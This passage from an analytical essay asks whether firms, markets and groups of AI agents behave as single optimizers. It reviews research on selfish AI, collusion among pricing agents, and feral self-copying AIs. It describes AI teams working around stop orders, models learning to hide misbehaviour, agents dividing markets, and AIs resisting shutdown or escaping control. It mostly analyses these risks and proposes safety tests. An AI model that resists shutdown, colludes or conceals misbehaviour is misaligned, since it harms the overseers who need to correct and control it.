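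The firms in a market might each be maximizers, whatever the market does as a whole. Economists have argued that competition makes them so. Armen Alchian proposed in 1950 that profitable firms survive, whether through skill or luck, so economists can predict what surviving firms will be like without knowing their motives. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they were maximizing their returns, because those that don't come close to doing so go out of business.

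Abram Demski, whose distinction between selection and control came up in the third section, thinks this misreads selection. Selection mostly removes firms that lose money, and a firm that brings in as much as it spends can last indefinitely. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, a firm sells 100 − 4*p* units at a price of *p* dollars, and its rent is $80. The most profitable price is $17.50, which leaves $145 after rent. A firm that simply adds 20 per cent to the production cost charges $12 and also survives, with $24 left after rent.

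Demski offers two pieces of evidence. Real companies usually set prices by adding a markup to their costs, instead of working out where an extra sale would stop being profitable. The world's airlines made a total net profit of only $36 billion from 1945 to the end of the century, 0.8 per cent of revenue, then lost $49 billion in the following decade.

Neither is decisive. If a 1 per cent price rise always reduces sales by about *e* per cent, the most profitable price is

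cost × *e*/(*e* − 1),

which is itself a fixed markup. It is 20 per cent when *e* is 6 and 50 per cent when *e* is 3. The real question is whether a firm raises its markup when its customers become less sensitive to price, which is Kenton's test for an agent. Low margins are also what standard theory predicts when maximizers compete with each other. Ten years of losses are better evidence for Demski, because they suggest that selection can be slow to remove even unprofitable firms. Alchian's own argument also fits Demski's view better than Friedman's, since it requires profits but not the highest possible profits.

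*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out a further weakness in selection among companies. Companies vary and undergo selection, but they can't copy themselves. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful, and large differences in efficiency between companies persist for a long time.

The Price equation shows why this matters. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms with a productivity of 1.2 and half from firms with a productivity of 1. If the more productive firms grow to 60 per cent of output, average productivity rises by 0.02. But if their productivity slips to 1.15 as they grow, that lowers the average by 0.03, leaving it 0.01 below where it started.

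### A planner inside a selection process

A company also learns very little from bankruptcy. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes it as one bit of feedback spread over billions of decisions, from hiring an accountant to choosing a city. Companies therefore rely on faster methods, such as forecasts, accounts and planning software, which can be wrong about what keeps a company in business. Bankruptcy is slow and wasteful, but it eventually removes companies whose internal methods have become too inaccurate.

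The economist Ronald Coase argued that so much activity takes place inside firms, where managers give orders, because bargaining over every task in a market costs too much. A company therefore differs from the market around it on most of the checks.

| Check | A typical market | A typical company |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction** | Provable in special cases, such as traffic | Often toward profit, sales or growth |
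| **Steadiness** | Changes with who is wealthy | Changes with managers and owners |
| **Foresight** | In the traders, whose forecasts affect prices | Yes, managers compare plans before acting |
| **Resistance** | Yes, shortages raise prices and attract substitutes | Yes, sometimes before any interference |
| **One agent** | Rarely, since people can veto trades | Partly, since managers can overrule departments |

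When news breaks of a planned ban on a chemical, its price may move immediately because traders expect a shortage, so a market can pass the test for anticipation from the sixth section. But nobody has to choose a response for the market as a whole. A company that makes the chemical, by contrast, can compare lobbying, moving abroad and developing a replacement, then commit the entire organization to one of them before the ban becomes law. The argument from instrumental convergence therefore applies to companies to some extent, and to a market mainly through the companies in it.

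### Local rewards that serve a common goal

Managers can also change what the parts of a company pursue, for instance by paying departments differently. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, work out which rewards make self-interested parts raise a common quantity *G*. They call a system *factored* if a change by any one agent alone raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises *G*. Individual rewards that add up to *G* aren't enough to make a system factored, since the drivers' travel times add up to the total and their choices still increase it.

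Giving every agent *G* itself as its reward meets the condition, but each agent then has trouble learning what it contributed. Wolpert and Tumer instead propose

reward = *G* − *G* without the agent.

They named it the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed. The proof is that the agent's choices can't affect the second term, so anything that raises the reward must raise *G* by the same amount. The designer computes the second term by deleting the agent, along with whatever its action affected, from the record of what happened, and doesn't need to predict how the others would have behaved in the agent's absence.

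In Braess's network, let *G* be minus the total travel time, and suppose all 4,000 drivers use the link. Removing one driver would save about 160 minutes, 80 of that driver's own travel time and 80 spread across the other drivers. If that driver took an old route instead, removing them would save only about 125 minutes. The new reward is therefore higher if the driver switches back, even though their own trip lengthens from 80 minutes to 85. If the driver's reward were *G* itself, switching would change it by 35 minutes in a total of 320,000, which ordinary daily variation would hide.

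Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea in simulated data networks of 5 to 18 routers, where each router learned from an approximate version of this reward. They compared it with the usual method, in which each router sends data along the path with the lowest current routing cost for its own traffic. In one network under moderate load, adding a link raised the average cost per packet from 66.5 to 73.0 under the usual method but lowered it from 66.7 to 64.5 under the new reward. Across the tests, the usual method's cost was up to 32 per cent higher.

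However, a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the traffic made some of the learning routers' decisions. Without this help, the routers did worse than the usual method on one of the larger networks. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the choice of reward than for the routers' ability to learn from it.

A factored system can still get stuck. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, notes that its equilibria are the points where no agent can raise *G* by changing only its own choice. Several agents might still be able to raise *G* by changing their choices together. The two agents in the previous section who both choose 0 are stuck in this way.

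The same design problem has returned with teams of language models. *Maestro* (2025) reports that most existing training methods give a whole team one reward, which doesn't identify what each member contributed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes *difference rewards*, which compare the actual result with what would have happened if a default action had replaced one of the actions taken. For language models, this means either running the task again with the default action or estimating the result.

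Better local rewards reduce the waste that keeps a distributed process from reaching a particular goal *G*. This helps if *G* is what people want, but if *G* is only a proxy, such as a company's quarterly sales, every department now pursues it more effectively, and the harm from over-optimizing it can grow.

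## Applying the checks to groups of AI agents

People who set up a group of AI agents have to choose what it should pursue, as a manager does for a department, but they have more control over its members. They can write each agent's instructions, copy it a million times and decide which agents may contact each other. Whether the group counts as an optimizer depends on how they use this control. The answer differs between a team that one client sets up for one task, many copies of one model working for different users, and an open economy of agents with different owners.

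### Proposals that a group will get there first

Several researchers think that general or superhuman ability may appear first in a group of agents rather than in a single system. They largely agree about where the ability would come from but make different assumptions about whether the group would have a goal.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services working together, each with a limited task, than from one general agent. In his account, the people who order the services have goals, but the collection as a whole doesn't need one. However, limiting each service doesn't guarantee that the collection will be limited. The actor-critic system in the eighth section sought reward although neither of its parts did.

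In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into what they call patchwork AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any task people routinely do. A patchwork AGI would be a group of agents that meets this definition together, though no agent meets it alone. In their example, no single agent can produce a financial report. One agent takes the order, asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the revenue figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trend, then combines the results.

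The argument that general ability could emerge from a network of AI agents is mostly economic. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialized models, which can pass work to each other using common communication standards. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if it becomes nearly free, general ability could arrive suddenly, perhaps with a better program for distributing tasks.

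Tomašev and colleagues leave open whether a group of AI agents would have a goal of its own. The agents might form something like a corporation, with aims that differ from those of its members, or they might trade in a market without sharing any aim. To recognize patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve and looking for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. These methods would measure ability, so they would flag a cluster that kept getting better at whatever its customers ordered, even if it had no goal of its own. Someone would still have to test whether the cluster behaves as one agent.

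Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, come closest to denying that the group as a whole would have a goal. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, with billions of people and even more AI agents working in shifting combinations, and they want conflict among the members to serve as a check on power. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were also social, and give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

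Evans and colleagues also cite their finding that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 get better answers by simulating a debate among several points of view. This evidence supports their conclusion less well than they suggest. The debate ends in one answer to one question, so a model can simulate many points of view and still act as one agent. They themselves say that a corporation acts with a collective agency that no member fully controls.

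Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI agents might form automated corporations with motives of their own, or an economy in which prices coordinate agents that each follow local incentives. They leave open which form will arise in which situation, but think the people who design the rules could influence this.

### A team with one task

Suppose a client asks a team of AI agents to prove a conjecture in number theory. One agent coordinates the work, the others try different approaches, and a computer checks the finished proof.

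A team like this passes most of the checks easily. Its direction is toward a proof, and that direction is steady because the theorem stays the same while the agents work. The team has foresight if the agents plan which intermediate results to attempt. An observer who knows the theorem can also predict much of what the team will do, for example that agents will abandon an approach once another agent has shown it is hopeless. Treating the team as one agent is then the simplest way to predict its behavior.

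The client wants a team of agents to work around a dead end in a proof, but working around the client's attempt to stop the project is the danger that Omohundro described. A developer can distinguish the two by interrupting many runs halfway through. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, a server fails. In the rest, the agents receive an order to stop and lose the same amount of computing power. A safe team restarts its work after the server failure but not after the order.

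The other danger is over-optimizing a proxy. In mathematics the proxy is unusually good because a computer can check every step, although people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A financial report has no such checker. If the client rewards reports that look convincing, every member of the team will get better at producing them.

Unlike a single agent, a team of agents can break a client's instructions because one agent didn't pass them on to another. Suppose the client says to use only published information, and the coordinating agent asks a second agent for last quarter's revenue without mentioning the restriction. The second agent finds the number in a leaked document and returns it, which follows the request it was given but violates the client's restriction.

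### Many copies of one model

A million copies of one model serving a million users naturally compares to a clonal group, which Gardner and Grafen's theory treats as a single adapted unit. The copies have identical weights, so no copy can spread its weights at another's expense. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to reduce misalignment within a collective. Genewein and colleagues add that AI agents can exchange information much faster than people, so an AI chief executive could talk to every employee and would need few layers of management.

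Copies of an AI model don't share a goal just because they have identical weights. Clonal animals have the same interests because natural selection favoured whatever helped their shared genes to spread. Training favours answers that score well, which gives a copy no particular reason to help other copies. If one copy bargains for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, one tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it, so modelling the pair as one agent would predict their behaviour badly.

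Even copies that share a goal can coordinate badly, as the two agents in the eighth section did when they both kept choosing 0. It is also unclear how much a group of copies can do that one copy with more time can't. Genewein and colleagues note that specialization among today's agents is often superficial, and that most of the gains come from working in parallel.

Copies of an AI agent tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 5 per cent of the faults in some software. If their errors are independent, all three will miss one fault in 8,000 (0.05³ = 0.000125). If they are copies that overlook the same faults, all three will miss one in 20. Similarly, a million copies that respond to a piece of news by selling the same shares could start a crash without communicating.

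Groups of copies can also develop habits that no individual copy shows. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli paired language-model agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. A pair earned points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 to 200 agents still settled on one name, and a small committed minority could switch a group to a new one. The groups also favoured some names over others even when an agent tested alone had no preference, a bias that a developer would miss by testing one copy at a time.

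The comparison with clones is even weaker if the copies keep memories or exchange instructions. The weights stay the same, but text that persuades agents to pass it on will spread among them, whether or not it helps their users. Such text would resemble the defective viruses described in the fifth section, which spread inside yeast cells. Genewein and colleagues list these cascades of persuasion among the unsolved problems.

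Copies of a model that serve different users don't usually behave as one agent. They could start to if training had given the model a goal that took priority over users' instructions, since every copy would have that goal. This is a reason to worry about inner misalignment even in a model that people use only for small tasks.

### What happens in an open society of agents

The largest test of an open society of AI agents took place on MoltBook, a social network where more than two million of them post, comment and vote. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether the society could do better than its best member. They placed their own agents there, disguised as ordinary participants, to post three kinds of task. Some posts contained questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. Others contained school arithmetic, with the necessary facts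 scattered across several comments. The easiest task was to continue a sequence of numbers.

| Task | Posts | Posts that no ordinary agent answered | What the replies contained |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Very hard questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer in 4 threads |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 correct answers in 12 attempts |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | The correct next number in 6 of 17 comments |

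Two of the models that commonly run agents on MoltBook did far better alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent of the hard questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent, while only 0.19 per cent of the posts received a correct comment. Most of this gap arises because most posts received no comments. The researchers asked the models directly, but agents on MoltBook could ignore the posts. Of the 35 questions that attracted comments, Claude answered seven correctly and GPT-5.2 answered five, while four received a correct comment and three were answered correctly by the discussion as a whole. These numbers are too small to show much about the quality of joint reasoning.

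Over three quarters of the comments on the hard questions were superficial or irrelevant. When Li and colleagues removed the explicit answers from the discussions and gave the rest to nine models as background, three models did better and five did worse. Elsewhere on the platform, even popular posts rarely led to more than one round of replies.

The society of agents on MoltBook showed no direction toward solving problems, despite its size. This counts against any claim that scale alone produces a superhuman collective. It is weaker evidence about an economy in which agents earn money for useful answers, because agents on MoltBook had little reason to reply. Open groups can still do harm. In July 2026, hundreds of agents joined in hacking Hugging Face after another agent supplied the goal.

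Agents that interact can still do badly as a group. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five language-model agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches and could then talk. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills every month. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tons grow to only 50, and the agents empty the lake in the second month.

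Piatti and colleagues ran this and two similar situations, involving a pasture and pollution, for up to twelve months. Even the best model sustained the resource to the end in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Agents that reason more don't necessarily cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested agents in games where each could pay into a fund shared by everyone, and could also pay to punish those who didn't contribute. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated less than some ordinary models. If the fund doubles the money and divides it among four agents, each dollar returns only 50 cents to the agent who paid it, so an agent reasoning carefully about its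 own return has a reason to keep the dollar. Current models are much more capable than the ones tested, and could cooperate more or less than they did.

Sometimes agents cooperate at the expense of everyone else. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model agents that divided markets among themselves, also without explicit coordination.

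Such arrangements last because retaliation can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two sellers each earn $150 a week at the high price and $100 at the competitive one, and a seller who undercuts the other earns $200 for one week. Undercutting gains $50 that week, then loses $50 for every week the other seller responds with the competitive price, so more than one week of retaliation makes it a loss. The pair can therefore keep prices high without either program having to plan that far ahead. In a test that looks only at prices, the pair would also pass for a single agent, a monopolist, even if the sellers compete on everything else.

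Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still make things worse once other systems respond to it. They imagine rival booking agents that reserve more restaurant tables than their users need. The restaurants respond by overbooking, which leads to empty tables and hungry customers even though each booking agent has met its objective. They expect more capable agents to make this worse, because agents that exploit a pattern more aggressively give others more reason to change their behaviour.

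### Whether competition favours selfish AIs

The experiments above keep the population of agents fixed. Over longer periods, people drop some AI systems and copy others, and Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this will favour the wrong ones. He points out that natural selection needs only variation, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and differences in how widely the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies under competitive pressure would then adopt whatever works best, and an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it.

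In this argument, an AI counts as selfish because of how it behaves, regardless of what it intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls an AI selfish if it helps people build smarter systems that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control. In lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks adds that the mechanisms that usually produce altruism in nature would not make AIs altruistic towards humans. AIs share little information with humans, so relatedness, the *r* in Hamilton's rule, is close to zero. AIs would also stop benefiting from returning favours once humans have nothing useful to offer.

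Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks offered a series of verbal arguments where biologists and economists would have built a model. Lo and Zhao have since built one, described in the second section. Humans who can restore copies have something to offer, and in this model the outcome depends on how well they choose which copies to restore.

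In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made most dogs gentle by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Whether selfishness evolves depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to develop and release, the process is closer to domestication than to selection in the wild, and people mostly want AI systems that are obedient and helpful. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because engineers foresee some effects of their changes, make large leaps and borrow features from rival systems.

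Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial competition doesn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. They acknowledge that AI has more varied uses than a reactor and is more opaque, but note that people succeeded at selective breeding for centuries without understanding genes.

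The airline comparison leaves out that passengers risk their own lives on an unsafe plane, whereas a company that hires a manipulative AI may leave other people to bear the harm. Customers will select against traits that hurt them and that they can notice. But they may notice late, as when breeders accidentally produced poisonous potatoes, another of Boudry and Friederich's examples.

Whether human selection can curb selfish systems depends on how fast people remove them compared with how fast they spread. Suppose rule-breaking AIs earn their owners 10 per cent more than honest ones in each product cycle, and each type spreads in proportion to its earnings. The ratio of rule-breakers to honest AIs is then multiplied by 1.1 each cycle. If people detect and withdraw 5 per cent of the rule-breakers each cycle, the multiplier is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and rule-breaking still spreads. If they withdraw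 10 per cent, it is 0.99, and rule-breaking slowly declines. Rule-breaking declines only if people withdraw more than about 9 per cent of the rule-breakers each cycle.

An AI that hides its rule-breaking is caught less often. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI must already have selfish motives to hide them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's argument taken alone. But inner misalignment could produce the first selfish motives, and if people then removed only the AIs whose selfishness they could see, the AIs that hid it best would remain. Boudry and Friederich leave scenarios without a gradual build-up of selfishness out of their argument, but they don't rule them out.

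### Breeders, ecosystems and AIs that go feral

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, researchers with backgrounds in biology and AI, think domestication is a less comforting comparison. Their paper, whose abstract appears in *The Living Library's Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standard and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They believe AI development is moving from breeder toward ecosystem scenarios.

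Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers their objections one by one. They argue that farmers breed cattle for milk or colour, which doesn't affect who is in control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence and so close the intelligence gap that makes control possible. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people at chess without becoming harder to control. That shows a system can become more skilled without becoming more ambitious, but a chess program chooses only chess moves. Agents with bank accounts and internet access are a harder test of whether this holds.

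Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Some users will select for engagement or for getting past filters, even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry answers that thousands of breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that because their tastes vary, the models are less likely to converge on one selfish type. On this view, harm from an addictive chatbot would come from human greed, as harm from cigarettes does. The source of the harm matters more for assigning blame than for predicting harm, because thousands of users who each want a slightly more persuasive chatbot could together produce one that nobody would have asked for.

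They also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks current models deceive mostly because they continue the kind of story they are placed in, and that laboratories select against deception by retraining any model that shows it. The experiment by Baker and colleagues in the second section is evidence against relying on retraining, since models under strong pressure learned to hide their misbehaviour. Boudry has a stronger case about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem, but humans chose the programming tests that determine which agents produce successors.

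Boudry describes AIs that copy themselves without human supervision as going feral. He and Friederich agree with the other side that competition among such AIs could produce systems that seek power and resist being switched off. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) says that writing the paper made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously. He says Friederich now worries less about them but remains concerned about other dangers.

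They differ about what would follow. Incomplete attempts to remove feral AIs would favour those hardest to remove, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, but mentions one exception in a footnote, our own ancestors, who drove many large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AIs would face more capable opponents than those animals did.

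In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) reply that regulators can't act on the difference between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements.

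Epidemiology suggests a test for AI agents that copy themselves. Let *R* be the average number of further copies that each unsupervised copy makes before someone removes it. If 100 copies escape and *R* is 0.8, they and their descendants will total about 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 before dying out. If *R* is 1.2, the tenth generation alone will contain about 620 copies. A regulator could require developers to show, in a sealed test network, that *R* stays well below 1. The margin matters because any copies that avoid removal may pass on whatever helped them avoid it, which would raise *R*.

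Boudry seems right that people still control most AI reproduction, so Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow from competition alone. But Müller and colleagues also seem right that this control can weaken gradually, before any AI escapes.

### Verdicts and remedies

The table gives the usual verdict for each arrangement. A particular group may differ, and one arrangement can turn into another, for instance if a few coordinating agents come to direct most of an open economy.

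| Check | Team with one task | Copies serving different users | Open economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction** | Yes, toward the measure of success | Only within each user's task | Sometimes, as when sellers push prices up |
| **Steadiness** | Yes, until the client changes the task | Shared habits last until retraining | Depends on owners, wealth and rules |
| **Foresight** | Yes, especially with a coordinator | In each copy | In the agents, rarely in the whole |
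| **Resistance** | To obstacles, and possibly to stop orders | Little, unless the copies share a goal | Possible without a plan, as in price collusion |
| **Selection among members** | Little | Among instructions and memories | Yes, and strongest if agents copy themselves |
| **Behaves as one agent** | Usually | Usually not, but errors coincide | Rarely, except for groups such as cartels |
| **Main threat arguments** | Instrumental convergence, over-optimizing a proxy | Inner misalignment in every copy | Competition without a villain |
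| **Main remedy** | Correct the goal and its measure | Correct the shared model and add different ones | Change the incentives and rules |

The client can correct a team's goal in one place, provided the correction reaches every agent. The coordinator should attach the client's restrictions to every task it hands out. The developer should test stop orders on the whole team, because the team may replace an agent that stops when asked.

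When AI agents are copies of one model, retraining that model corrects all of them, which is a great advantage over retraining a million people. But any mistake in the retraining also spreads to every copy. Developers should therefore test groups of copies as well as single ones, and have a different model review important work.

Correcting individual agents achieves little in an open economy. In the fishing example, suppose a developer persuades one of the five agents to take 10 tons while the others continue to take 15. They leave 30 tons of fish instead of 25. The fish grow back to 60 tons, but the agents still empty the lake in the second month. A limit of 10 tons per agent preserves the fish indefinitely, even if every agent remains as greedy as before.

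Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of such rules. Agents would trade in a market separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They would get outside information only through approved channels, and people would verify transactions before they affected the real world. Safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole market and outside regulation would add protection. Tomašev and colleagues say the layers will be robust if they mostly fail for different reasons.

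Evans and colleagues compare such rules to those of a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. They want governments to use AI systems with values such as fairness and transparency to audit the AI systems of companies and other parts of government. But if the auditors are copies of the model they audit, they may miss the same problems it does.

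Hendrycks proposes an AI "Leviathan", a group of AI agents that restrains any agent acting selfishly at others' expense. The group would have to be strong enough to overrule the rest of the economy, and its members would have to act together. That would make it a team with one task, and people would need to make sure they could still correct its goal and shut it down.
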